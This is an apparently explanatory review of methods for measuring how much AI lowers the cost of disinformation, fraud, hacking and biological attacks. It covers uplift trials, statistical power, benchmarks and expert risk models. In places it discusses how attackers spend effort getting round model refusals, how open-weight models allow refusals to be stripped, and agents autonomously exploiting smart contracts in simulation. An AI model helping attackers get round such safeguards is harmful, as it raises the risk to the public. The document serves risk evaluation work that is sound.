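# How Much AI Cuts Attackers' Costs: Measurements from Disinformation, Fraud, Hacking and Biology

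## What an attack costs, and what AI could change

Disinformation, fraud, hacking and biological attacks all take time, money and training, and expose attackers to arrest. AI can lower some of these costs, but measurements of how much differ widely. Xiao, Killian and colleagues staged simulated attacks in which ten AI models between them produced working exploits for 207 of 405 blockchain programs. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) could not confirm any material benefit to non-experts who planned biological attacks. These results are hard to compare because the first study counted what models did on their own, while the second compared people who had a model with people who had a search engine. Comparing such figures requires a common account of what an attack costs and which part of that cost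 each study examined.

The AI discussed here is mostly language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. A chatbot is a language model that answers a person's questions while the person does the work. An agent is a language model that runs tools and carries out many steps itself, "with little to no human oversight" (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). Companies that offer models over the internet use safeguards against misuse, meaning refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify outside its provider's control.

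### The parts of the cost

An attack's cost can be divided into five parts: labour time, money, skill, fixed set-up and the risk of being caught. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) instead assesses the cost of each stage of a computer attack by the time, effort and knowledge it requires, and by how easily the attacker can repeat it against other targets. Some attacks can be repeated at almost no extra cost, while others require the full labour again for every victim.

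Skill is harder to treat as a cost than time or money. It can partly be counted as money, because a trained attacker's hours cost more than a beginner's. But if someone cannot do a step and cannot hire anyone who can, no amount of extra time will make up for that.

Fixed set-up is what the attacker pays for once, before the first attempt, such as writing the software, renting servers or building a false company. The more attempts follow, the less it adds to the cost of each. A set-up of $10,000 adds $1,000 to each of ten attempts, but $1 to each of ten thousand. AI has its own set-up cost. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of the contest between attackers and defenders, assumes that attackers pay a fixed sum to adopt AI, however little they use it. On that assumption, AI helps attackers who make many attempts more than those who make few.

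The risk of being caught adds an expected loss to the cost of an attack. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent chance of a punishment that the attacker would pay $50,000 to avoid, the risk adds $500 to the cost of each attempt. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a model of attacks on mobile networks, subtracts both this expected loss and the fixed development cost from what an attacker earns. In the model, attackers who would make no profit don't attack. Someone with much to lose may therefore never try an attack that is otherwise cheap.

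*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats safeguards as added labour. An attacker has to spend hours getting round refusals and replacing banned accounts, on top of the hours that the attack itself needs. If the evasion takes longer than the model's help saves, the attacker would spend less time working without the model. Most of this extra work disappears with a downloaded open-weight model, because there is no account to ban and the user can alter the model to remove the refusals.

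### Cost per success

Most attacks fail, so the cost of one attempt is not yet the cost of getting anything. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs on average 1/p attempts for one success, and

cost per success = C / p.

The attack is worthwhile for the attacker when this figure is below the value of a success. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives an equivalent condition: the benefit of a success, times the chance that the defender fails to block the attack, must exceed the cost of launching it.

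Xiao and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5, an OpenAI model, once against each of 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. None of the contracts had a known flaw, and all the runs took place in a simulator. The runs cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 each, and the agent found two flaws it could exploit. So C is $1.22, p is 2/2,849, or about 0.0007, and the cost per success is $1,738. The exploits brought in $1,847 on average, which leaves a profit of $109 each.

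That margin is thin, and the estimate of p is based on only two finds. With one find instead of two, the cost per success would have been $3,476 and the sweep would have lost money. A standard 95 per cent interval around a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the cost per success could be anywhere from roughly $480 to $14,400. The $1.22 covers only the fee for running the model, not the labour of building the agent or any risk of arrest. But Xiao and colleagues regard their cost as a rough upper bound, because most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and a thief could screen out many hopeless ones beforehand. Screening would raise p and leave C about the same.

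Dividing C by p assumes that attempts are alike and that the attacker can keep making them. This is nearly true for mass email. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that a failed intrusion costs the attacker little unless it reveals techniques or infrastructure to the defenders. When it does, each failure makes the next attempt more expensive or less likely to work, so C/p is too low. The ratio hardly matters for a lone attacker who can afford only one attempt. Clymer and colleagues, who consider large-scale harm, count an effort as an attempt only if a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks on it. Such a person could make one attempt, or perhaps two, so the relevant figure is p.

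### Three effects that share a name

Uplift is how much more a person can do, or how much more cheaply they can do it, with AI than without it. The field uses the word more loosely, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading organisations' definitions contradict one another. The research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute applies it to help in causing real-world harm, and OpenAI, which has rarely used the word, applies it to changes between versions of a model.

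Even under one definition, three different effects go by the name. AI can make an attempt cheaper, which lowers C. It can make an attempt likelier to succeed, which raises p. Or it can let people try who could not have tried before, which raises the number of attackers, N. If every attacker spends the same budget B, the expected number of successful attacks is

N × (B / C) × p.

Halving C, doubling p and doubling N each double the total, but defenders see different changes. They see more attempts when C halves, equally many but more effective attempts when p doubles, and unfamiliar attackers when N doubles.

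Other authors draw similar distinctions. Rodriguez and colleagues separate "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which adds speed and scale. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes the probability of success, the number of attacks, and the ability to attack larger and better defended victims, which changes the value of a success as well as its cost. To judge whether a danger is new, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) considers whether existing tools could already let the same kind of attacker produce the same outcome at the same scale and cost.

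Researchers who measure one effect learn little about the other two. Suppose they time people writing fraudulent messages and find that AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $10 to $7.30. They still don't know the cost per success, because they haven't measured how often the messages work. If the success rate stays at 1 per cent, the cost per success falls from $1,000 to $730. If the cheaper messages are also less convincing and the rate falls to 0.73 per cent, the cost per success is still $1,000.

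A study's design often determines which effect it can measure. Clymer and colleagues describe each attacker by a curve that relates the time spent on an attempt to its chance of success. AI shifts the curve, so the attacker can have the same chance in less time or a better chance in the same time. Researchers who fix the time and compare results will find a change in p, while those who fix the result and compare hours will find a change in C. Neither design measures how many people would try. Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts per year is the same with AI as without. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though a developer can choose values that err towards caution.

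The number of attackers can also rise while their average success rate falls. For example, if a hundred skilled attackers make one attempt each and succeed 10 per cent of the time, they have ten successes. If a new tool doesn't help them but brings in 400 beginners, who also make one attempt each and succeed 2 per cent of the time, there are eight more. Successful attacks rise by 80 per cent, while the average success rate drops to 3.6 per cent. A trial on the skilled attackers would correctly find no uplift but miss the whole increase.

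### The bottleneck

AI rarely touches every part of an attack. Let s be the share of the cost that it touches and k the factor by which it cuts that share. The rest stays as it was, so

new cost / old cost = (1 − s) + s / k.

A scam might take ten hours per victim, three for writing and seven for phone calls and moving the money. If AI makes the writing ten times faster (s = 0.3, k = 10), the three hours shrink to 18 minutes but the other seven remain, so the total falls only to 0.73 of what it was. Even if the writing took no time, the total would not fall below 0.70. If the same tenfold saving applied to nine of the ten hours (s = 0.9), the total would fall to 0.19, or just under two hours, with a floor of 0.10. The one hour that AI does not touch would then make up more than half of the remaining time, so a further improvement in the tool would save much less time than the first.

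Computer scientists know this relation as Amdahl's law, which describes how little a program gains from extra processors when part of its work has to run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people do with AI. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design, where making a fifth of the job 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster, and even an unlimited speedup of that fifth would raise the figure only to 1.25. The second paper also cautions that real work does not run strictly in sequence, which is true of attacks too. The costs of all the steps add up, but when steps run in parallel the slowest one determines the finishing date, so AI can affect a large share of the cost but only a small share of the time.

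A bottleneck can be in p as well as in C. If an attack needs three steps that a beginner completes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02, the attack succeeds once in 200 tries. Perfect help with the first two steps raises that to only once in 50. This is usually the situation when the hard step is manual or physical and the help comes as text.

A large k in one step is therefore weak evidence about an attack until someone has established how much that step contributes. So Rodriguez and colleagues start with the attacks. They drew on more than 12,000 attempts to misuse AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had catalogued, chose representative types of attack, and looked for the stages attackers find hardest, to test AI on those. They propose combining the savings into one score, weighted by how common or critical each attack or stage is, much as a price index weights goods.

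### The choice of baseline

Both k and any change in p depend on what the attacker would have used otherwise. The figures below are invented and describe a single task that a new model completes for $40 in time and fees.

| What the attacker would otherwise use | Cost without the new model | Cost with it | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | $800 | $40 | 20 |
| A search engine | $200 | $40 | 5 |
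| A hired criminal service | $80 | $40 | 2 |
| Last year's model | $60 | $40 | 1.5 |

All four factors are correct, but each measures something different, and a headline that gives one without its baseline is nearly meaningless. One baseline that is easy to forget is the price of hiring someone to carry out the attack. A hired service supplies skill as well as labour, so a model that replaces skill may matter a great deal to a beginner with no money but very little to a gang that can pay for the service.

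OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* measures biological and chemical risk against two baselines. A model belongs in the lowest tier if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, and reaches the next tier if it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools available in 2021. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to relying on last year's model as the baseline because, unlike the 2021 tools, it changes with each release. If six releases each cut an attacker's cost by 15 per cent, each looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they reduce the cost to 38 per cent of its original level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes the same point about small risks that add up. Underestimating the total is a permanent error with open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once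 people have downloaded it.

Comparing a release with its rivals still makes sense, because withholding an open-weight model protects hardly anyone if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) called the risk a model adds beyond existing alternatives its marginal risk, and judged the research of the time insufficient to estimate it. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

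Experiments most often use ordinary internet search as the baseline, but keeping that baseline free of AI is becoming harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants in the group without AI can use a commercial chatbot at home after hours. Either kind of AI access helps the comparison group, so the measured uplift is smaller than the true uplift.

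## Trials that compare people with and without AI

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI tend to differ from people who don't. They may be keener or better with computers, and so would have done better even without AI. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, so researchers can attribute any gap too large to be due to chance to the AI.

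For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed concerned misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with risky laboratory biology. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025. It is a good worked example because its design is unusually well documented.

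### From an attacker to an estimate

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they decide which kind of attacker to study and recruit people who resemble that attacker in the respect that seems to matter most. Hong and colleagues chose beginners who work alone, and recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Gupta and colleagues, who work mainly at Amazon, required participants in their biological scenarios to have taken at least one college course in the life sciences but not to have finished a degree in them. Both groups count as novices, but they represent different attackers, so a result for one may not hold for the other. Convenience also distorts the choice. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, companies that test their own employees may get people with more technical sophistication than many real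 attackers.

An independent statistician then assigned 77 of the Boston participants to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, using a public source of random numbers so that nobody could influence the assignment. Hong and colleagues kept everyone in the main analysis, including the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. Leaving them out would have partly undone the randomisation, because people who quit the AI group may differ from people who quit the internet group.

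The baseline was the internet without AI. Both groups could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read forums but not post on them. The AI group also had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet group. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being assigned to a group. Training only the AI group could have inflated the difference between the groups, because a course on prompting can also teach some biology.

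The task has to resemble part of an attack without being dangerous. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and sets out what a good task needs. Above all, it must be safe, even when a beginner makes a mistake. It should also be so hard that hardly anyone in the comparison group finishes it, since AI cannot raise a success rate that is already near 100 per cent. The researchers also want the task to match what the supposed attacker would do, to have segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and to end in a measurement rather than an opinion.

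Hong and colleagues set five laboratory tasks, three of which together modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless virus as the target. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and a list of goals, but no instructions. They could start some tasks only after completing an earlier one, which goes against the advice from Los Alamos. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results for individual tasks harder to interpret.

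Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, so only the staff can be blinded. In the Boston trial, participants handed in their samples under code names. Two couriers who had no part in the design, grading or analysis collected the samples, and staff assessed them in mixed batches without knowing which group had produced each one.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If an attempt costs the same with AI as without, the cost per success with AI could be anything from about four times as high to about 60 per cent lower.

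### How large an effect a trial can detect

The power of a trial is the probability that it produces a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. Suppose a share p₀ of people succeed without AI and a share p₁ with it, and each group has n people. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the estimated difference, is

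SE = √( [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n ).

In a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the estimated difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For that to happen four times out of five, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. With 76 people per group, a p₀ of 6 per cent and a p₁ of 21 per cent, the standard error is √((0.0564 + 0.1659) / 76), or 0.054. Multiplying this by 2.8 gives 0.15, which is the gap between 6 and 21 per cent. AI therefore has to more than triple the success rate for a trial of this size to detect the difference reliably.

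| True success rate with AI (6% without) | Power with 76 people per group | People per group needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10% | about 1,200 |
| 12% | 25% | about 350 |
| 15% | 45% | about 180 |
| 21% | 79% | about 78 |
| 30% | 98% | about 36 |

If AI doubled the success rate from 6 to 12 per cent, about three in four such trials would still show no significant difference.

Hong and colleagues had not planned for this. They had assumed that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and on those figures about 75 people per group give 90 per cent power. Experts and experienced forecasters whom they surveyed expected 12 and 27 per cent. The tasks then proved much harder than either the pilots or the experts had suggested. Working from the success rate they actually saw in the internet group, Hong and colleagues put their power at 36 per cent if AI doubled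 the odds of success and 73 per cent if it tripled them. (Their test looked only for an improvement, which makes it a little easier to pass than the one in the table.)

So "no significant difference" means that chance could explain the gap, and a small trial will often end that way whether or not the AI helps. To claim that AI made no important difference, researchers must name in advance the smallest difference that would matter and show that the interval excludes it. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests considering one when researchers expect little or no effect. If the smallest effect that matters is a doubled success rate, the Boston trial fails the test, because its interval reaches 2.62. The result does count against a tripling, at least for these people, tasks and models.

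Many trials are smaller still. The median size among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110 people. If 6 per cent of people succeed without AI, a trial of that size with two equal groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement only when AI raises the success rate to about 25 per cent.

For new claims about the effects of AI, the 2026 guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05, because early studies set precedents and false positives are harmful in a young field. A trial then needs about 1.7 times as many people for the same statistical power. With 76 per group, the success rate with AI would have to reach about 27 per cent. The stricter threshold seems sensible for claims that AI makes office workers more productive. It is less obviously right for misuse, because a trial of the same size would miss more effects, and a missed effect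 may do far more harm than a false alarm.

### Which way the errors run

More participants would make a trial's estimate more precise but would not correct a bias in its design. Some common design weaknesses make AI look less useful to attackers than it is, some make it look more useful, and a few can do either.

If a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses AI, a true gap of 15 percentage points appears as about 11. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is a bigger problem in these trials than in drug trials, where patients who don't receive the drug usually can't get it elsewhere. Bonuses for success make cheating more tempting. In the Boston trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional use of AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Some researchers let participants admit to cheating at the end of the trial without a penalty.

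Unskilled use of the AI also shrinks the difference between the groups. Forty per cent of the AI group in Boston never uploaded an image, although models can help to diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. There is little evidence, though, that better users would have done much better. On cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, succeeded more often. Their estimate is fair for beginners with four hours of training in 2025, but it is probably too low for beginners with years of practice using chatbots.

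Refusals can make a trial understate how much AI helps, depending on the attacker. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking trial that RAND ran with 157 people for the UK's AI Security Institute. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker who uses a public chatbot would face such delays too, so the trial is right to count them. An attacker using an open-weight model without refusals would get more help than the trial shows. Hong and colleagues had the safety classifiers switched off, so their participants had, if anything, more help than the public would get. Providers can also tighten safeguards halfway through a study without announcing it, and the result is then an average over two different products.

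Paid participants are less determined than real attackers. When they give up early, fewer people succeed in either group, which leaves less room for a difference between the groups and so understates how much AI helps. But a chatbot may also keep people going who would otherwise have quit, and Aguirre and colleagues think this may explain part of their novices' early progress. A fanatic who would have carried on anyway gains nothing from that encouragement, so the trial overstates how much AI would help such an attacker. Participants who know they have AI may also try harder because they expect to do well, in which case part of the improvement comes from their confidence rather than the model's knowledge.

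Aguirre and colleagues compared completion times only among people who completed a challenge, which can give a misleading measure of AI's effect on speed because random assignment no longer makes the two groups comparable. Suppose ten people out of fifty finish without AI, in four hours each. With AI, ten equally able people finish in two hours, and ten weaker people, who would otherwise have failed, finish in six. Finishers average four hours in both groups, so AI appears to save no time. The comparison can also make AI look better than it is. If AI misleads slower workers and only the quick ones finish, the finishers look faster even though AI helped nobody. Hong and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging over everyone and counting people who never finished as having used all the time available.

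Many studies ask participants for a written plan and have experts grade it. This usually overstates how much AI helps, because language models are good at producing complete, fluent text, but an attacker still has to carry out the plan. Many of the practitioners consulted for *STREAM (ChemBio)* found such tasks highly dubious as a stand-in for a real attack. Grading a written plan can also understate the help, because it doesn't measure whether a chatbot would help when something goes wrong in the lab.

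Physical trials also omit parts of a real attack. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. If AI helps less with obtaining them than with the bench work, its effect on the whole attack is smaller than its effect in the trial. A null result applies only to the route tested, and AI may help more with a different one.

Finally, the models tested are old by the time the results are published, so the results will nearly always underestimate the present danger. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published in February 2026. The RAND trial ended in January 2026 and was published on 28 May, with mostly statistically insignificant estimates. Four weeks later the same team published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that AI as of April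 2026 made hacking capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had.

### Creating a plan and revising one

Companies deciding whether to release a model want a yes or no, but a trial gives them an estimate with an uncertainty interval. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a threshold framework that converts this result into a yes or no using a rule fixed in advance. They applied it to 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios.

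The design has three groups. A crossover group writes an attack plan on the first day with only a search engine, then revises it on the second day with the model's help. A control-only group works for one day with the search engine, and a treatment-only group works for one day with the model. Gupta and colleagues compare the treatment-only plans with all the first-day plans written without the model to measure generative uplift, the help in creating a plan from nothing. They compare the crossover group's two versions to measure revisionist uplift, the help in improving an existing plan. The distinction is useful because an attacker may need either kind of help, and in at least one domain the two effects had opposite signs.

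At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorist or criminal operations grade each plan without knowing whether its author had the model. They score the accuracy and completeness of each step and estimate its chance of success. Gupta and colleagues call the uplift material if the gain on at least one measure meets two conditions in both comparisons. The gain must be at least a tenth of the measure's range, and it must be significant at the 5 per cent level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons (with 20 comparisons, each needs a p-value below 0.0025). Further criteria cover the quality of the model's instructions and whether the plans' estimated chances of success exceed the success rate of past attempts of that kind.

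Fixing the rule beforehand stops a company from changing the threshold after seeing the results. But under this rule, oddly, a model that greatly helps people to create plans but not to revise them does not count as giving material uplift. A tenth of the range is also a strange threshold for a probability. If the model raised the estimated chance of success from 2 to 11 per cent, the gain of 9 points would fall short, although it would cut the cost per success by more than 80 per cent. Both features make the rule less likely to raise a false alarm but more likely to miss real uplift.

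The revision comparison has a bias in the opposite direction. The control-only group did not come back for a second day, so nobody revised a plan without the model. Part of any improvement on the second day may therefore come from the extra day's work. A fourth group that revised its plans with a search engine would have separated the effect of the model from that of the extra day. Without such a group, the revision comparison is more confounded than the generative one.

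### The case against testing

After watching volunteers work, Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They also think that regulators and designers do not currently face a decision that needs a single unambiguous answer. They recommend that researchers instead record in detail what people do at each step, which mistakes they make and how they deal with the AI, and give these observations as much weight as the numbers.

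In an early version of the pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, a model that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This led the researchers to suggest that models could, as a safeguard, decline to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. They would not have got this idea from a success rate. They could not have learned much from a significance test either, because with five people per group, Fisher's exact test reaches significance only if the numbers of successes differ by at least four.

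This is less convincing as a general argument against testing. Trials randomise because people differ, and larger groups reduce the noise those differences add. Observers who know which volunteers have AI may also see the help they expect, a bias that graders avoid if they don't know who had AI. And some decisions are yes or no, such as Amazon's decision about whether its model needed further mitigation before release. Detailed observation can explain how AI helps or fails to help, but it is a poor measure of how much, which an estimate of an attacker's costs requires.

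Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for the number of participants, based on the attacker's persistence. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of giving up after each failure, the AI group should have about 100 people, to detect a success rate of about 1 per cent. Even then, the chance of seeing at least one success is only 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The 2026 guidelines recommend that researchers both fix a main outcome in advance and collect chat logs, screen recordings and interviews. They favor reporting effect sizes with intervals over stating only whether a result is significant. Hong and colleagues took a similar approach, and their logs showed how many people never uploaded an image. Nobody has yet checked whether studies that follow the guidelines turn out better.

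### Reporting, cost and timing

Outsiders can judge these weaknesses only if the researchers say what they did. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that company reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a long planning task. Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

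*STREAM (ChemBio)* tries to fix this with a checklist for the reports that companies publish with new models. It covers six areas: the threat that a test relates to, how its makers built and scored it, how they got the model to perform, how well the model did, what they compared it with, and what they concluded. If details would be dangerous to publish, a company can show them to an independent body and print that body's statement instead. The standard is written for benchmarks and offers only preliminary advice on trials with people, such as describing how participants were recruited and stating what a small study has the statistical power to show. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the standard and found that even benchmark reporting still relatively neglected some aspects.

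Trials are also slow. One of the researchers behind the Boston trial shared personal lessons from it in a February 2026 post published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The researcher does not consider money the main obstacle, since two leading biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. People who can organise such a study are scarcer than money. Most of the cost is fixed, so the researcher thinks adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. But estimating the effect of each model separately requires a separate group for each, and dividing 150 people among three groups leaves only 50 in each, which worsens the problem of low statistical power.

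Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the Boston trial was running. The METR post therefore proposes trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with benchmarks for every release in between. The trials would show how far the benchmark scores can be trusted. This schedule works only if a company can still act on a bad result after release, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. It fails for open-weight models and wherever six months of exposure would be too dangerous. The post also recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

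Romero-Severson and colleagues also think running a trial for every release is impractical. They suggest that a consortium run one or a few large trials, identify exactly where AI helps people, and turn those findings into automated tests that researchers can run on each new model.

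## Estimates made without human participants

Researchers can also estimate how AI changes an attacker's costs without recruiting anyone, by running models on test tasks, asking experts for their judgement, or adding up wages and prices. These methods are quicker than a trial and can cover attacks that nobody could realistically stage with volunteers, such as espionage by a major state. But researchers have to make assumptions about human behaviour that they could have observed in a trial.

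### From a score to a cost ratio

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems without a human user. For hacking, the tasks are often capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises on a purpose-built system that a player solves by finding a hidden piece of text. To turn a score into a cost comparison, researchers need to know how often the model succeeds at a task (p), what one run costs (c), and how many hours a skilled person needs for the same task (t) at what wage (w). The cost of a run is mostly the token bill, which is the provider's charge for the fragments of text that the model reads and writes. If the person always succeeds,

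cost ratio = w × t / (c / p).

Suppose a specialist who charges $100 an hour needs four hours to do a task, and a model that costs $20 a run succeeds at it half the time. The model needs two runs on average to succeed, so it costs $40 per success, a tenth of the specialist's $400.

Human working times also provide a measure of a model's ability. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR, which developed the measure, times skilled people on many tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

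p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and a β of 1, a model succeeds at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The four hours are the human's; the model may finish in minutes. If the token bill grows in proportion to the task, at $5 for each hour of human work, the model is 16 times cheaper than the specialist on one-hour tasks but only 4 times cheaper on 16-hour tasks. Evaluators now measure horizons for hacking as well as for ordinary software work.

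The ratio accounts for failed runs only if p is the success rate of a single run, which headline scores often don't measure. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, it solved 12 of their 50 hacking challenges, or 24 per cent, but only 209 of its 1,270 runs succeeded, or 16 per cent. Using 24 per cent as p would underestimate the number of runs needed by about a third.

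Someone also has to check which runs succeeded. This can be automated for a capture-the-flag challenge, because the agent either finds the text or doesn't, but a person has to judge a laboratory protocol or a forged business proposal. If the specialist in the example spends half an hour checking each run, each run costs another $50. The cost per success then rises from $40 to $140, and the model is only 2.9 times cheaper. Few attackers could skip the checking on work that matters to them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's publications, includes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from the group's own work, in which no model met the group's standard for an employee.

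Benchmarks usually supply the target too. Thieves had already exploited the 405 blockchain programs on which Xiao and colleagues' ten models had so much success. Their agent succeeded on only two of the 2,849 programs with no known flaw. The two tests used different sets of models, so the success rates are not strictly comparable, but most of the gap must come from having to find a vulnerable target.

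Most benchmarks also lack an active defender. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluations concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected how well models could avoid detection or keep their access to a system, the stages where an active defender matters most. They also argue that defenders can learn little about what to do from a high score on one kind of challenge, because it doesn't show how the cost of a whole attack has changed.

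Some errors make AI look less useful than it is. Scores depend on elicitation, the skill and effort spent on getting a model's best performance, so a weak set-up can hide what the model can do. The human times used for comparison can also mislead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* points out that Cybench, a widely used set of capture-the-flag challenges, records the time of the fastest human team. An ordinary attacker would take longer and so would save more time by using AI.

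### Asking experts what a score means

The research organisation SaferAI led the work on *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, which uses expert judgement to get from benchmark scores to harm. The team modelled nine kinds of attack, from an amateur who redirects company invoices on a budget of $1,000 to a leading state that steals weapons designs. In each model,

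expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, the team divided the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do. An attack fails if any step fails, so they multiplied together the chances of completing each step given that the previous step succeeded.

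One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals copy and lock a company's data and demand payment. Without AI, the team assumes there are ten gangs of about ten people, with each gang attacking 200 firms a year and succeeding 6.4 per cent of the time. Each successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since 30 per cent of victims pay $550,000 each. The estimated total is $102 million a year. This figure measures harm to victims rather than criminal profit, because most of it is recovery costs that never reach the gangs.

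The model represents AI ability using scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report them. In October 2025 the best BountyBench result the team knew of came from an OpenAI agent that had detected five flaws. The experts needed a single level of ability to reason about, so the team converted this result into a cutoff on its list of 47 tasks, ranked from easiest to hardest. The five tasks the agent had solved were at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. Counting up from the easiest task, the team could include 14 tasks before the sum of their positions exceeded 113. The model therefore treats the agent as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14 and three much harder ones. The team admits that this procedure is imperfect.

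They then answered questions such as how many gangs there would be if attackers had an AI that could do every task up to a certain level. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. This was a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons so they can learn from each other without having to agree, and then make new estimates separately.

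Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached took part. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each of them, so the team didn't ask them about the other eight models. It had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds and make estimates for all nine models. One human expert looked through Claude's answers for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. With Claude's estimates for the AI of October 2025, 90 per cent of the results for ransomware against small firms lie between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a range whose upper end is about 200 times the lower.

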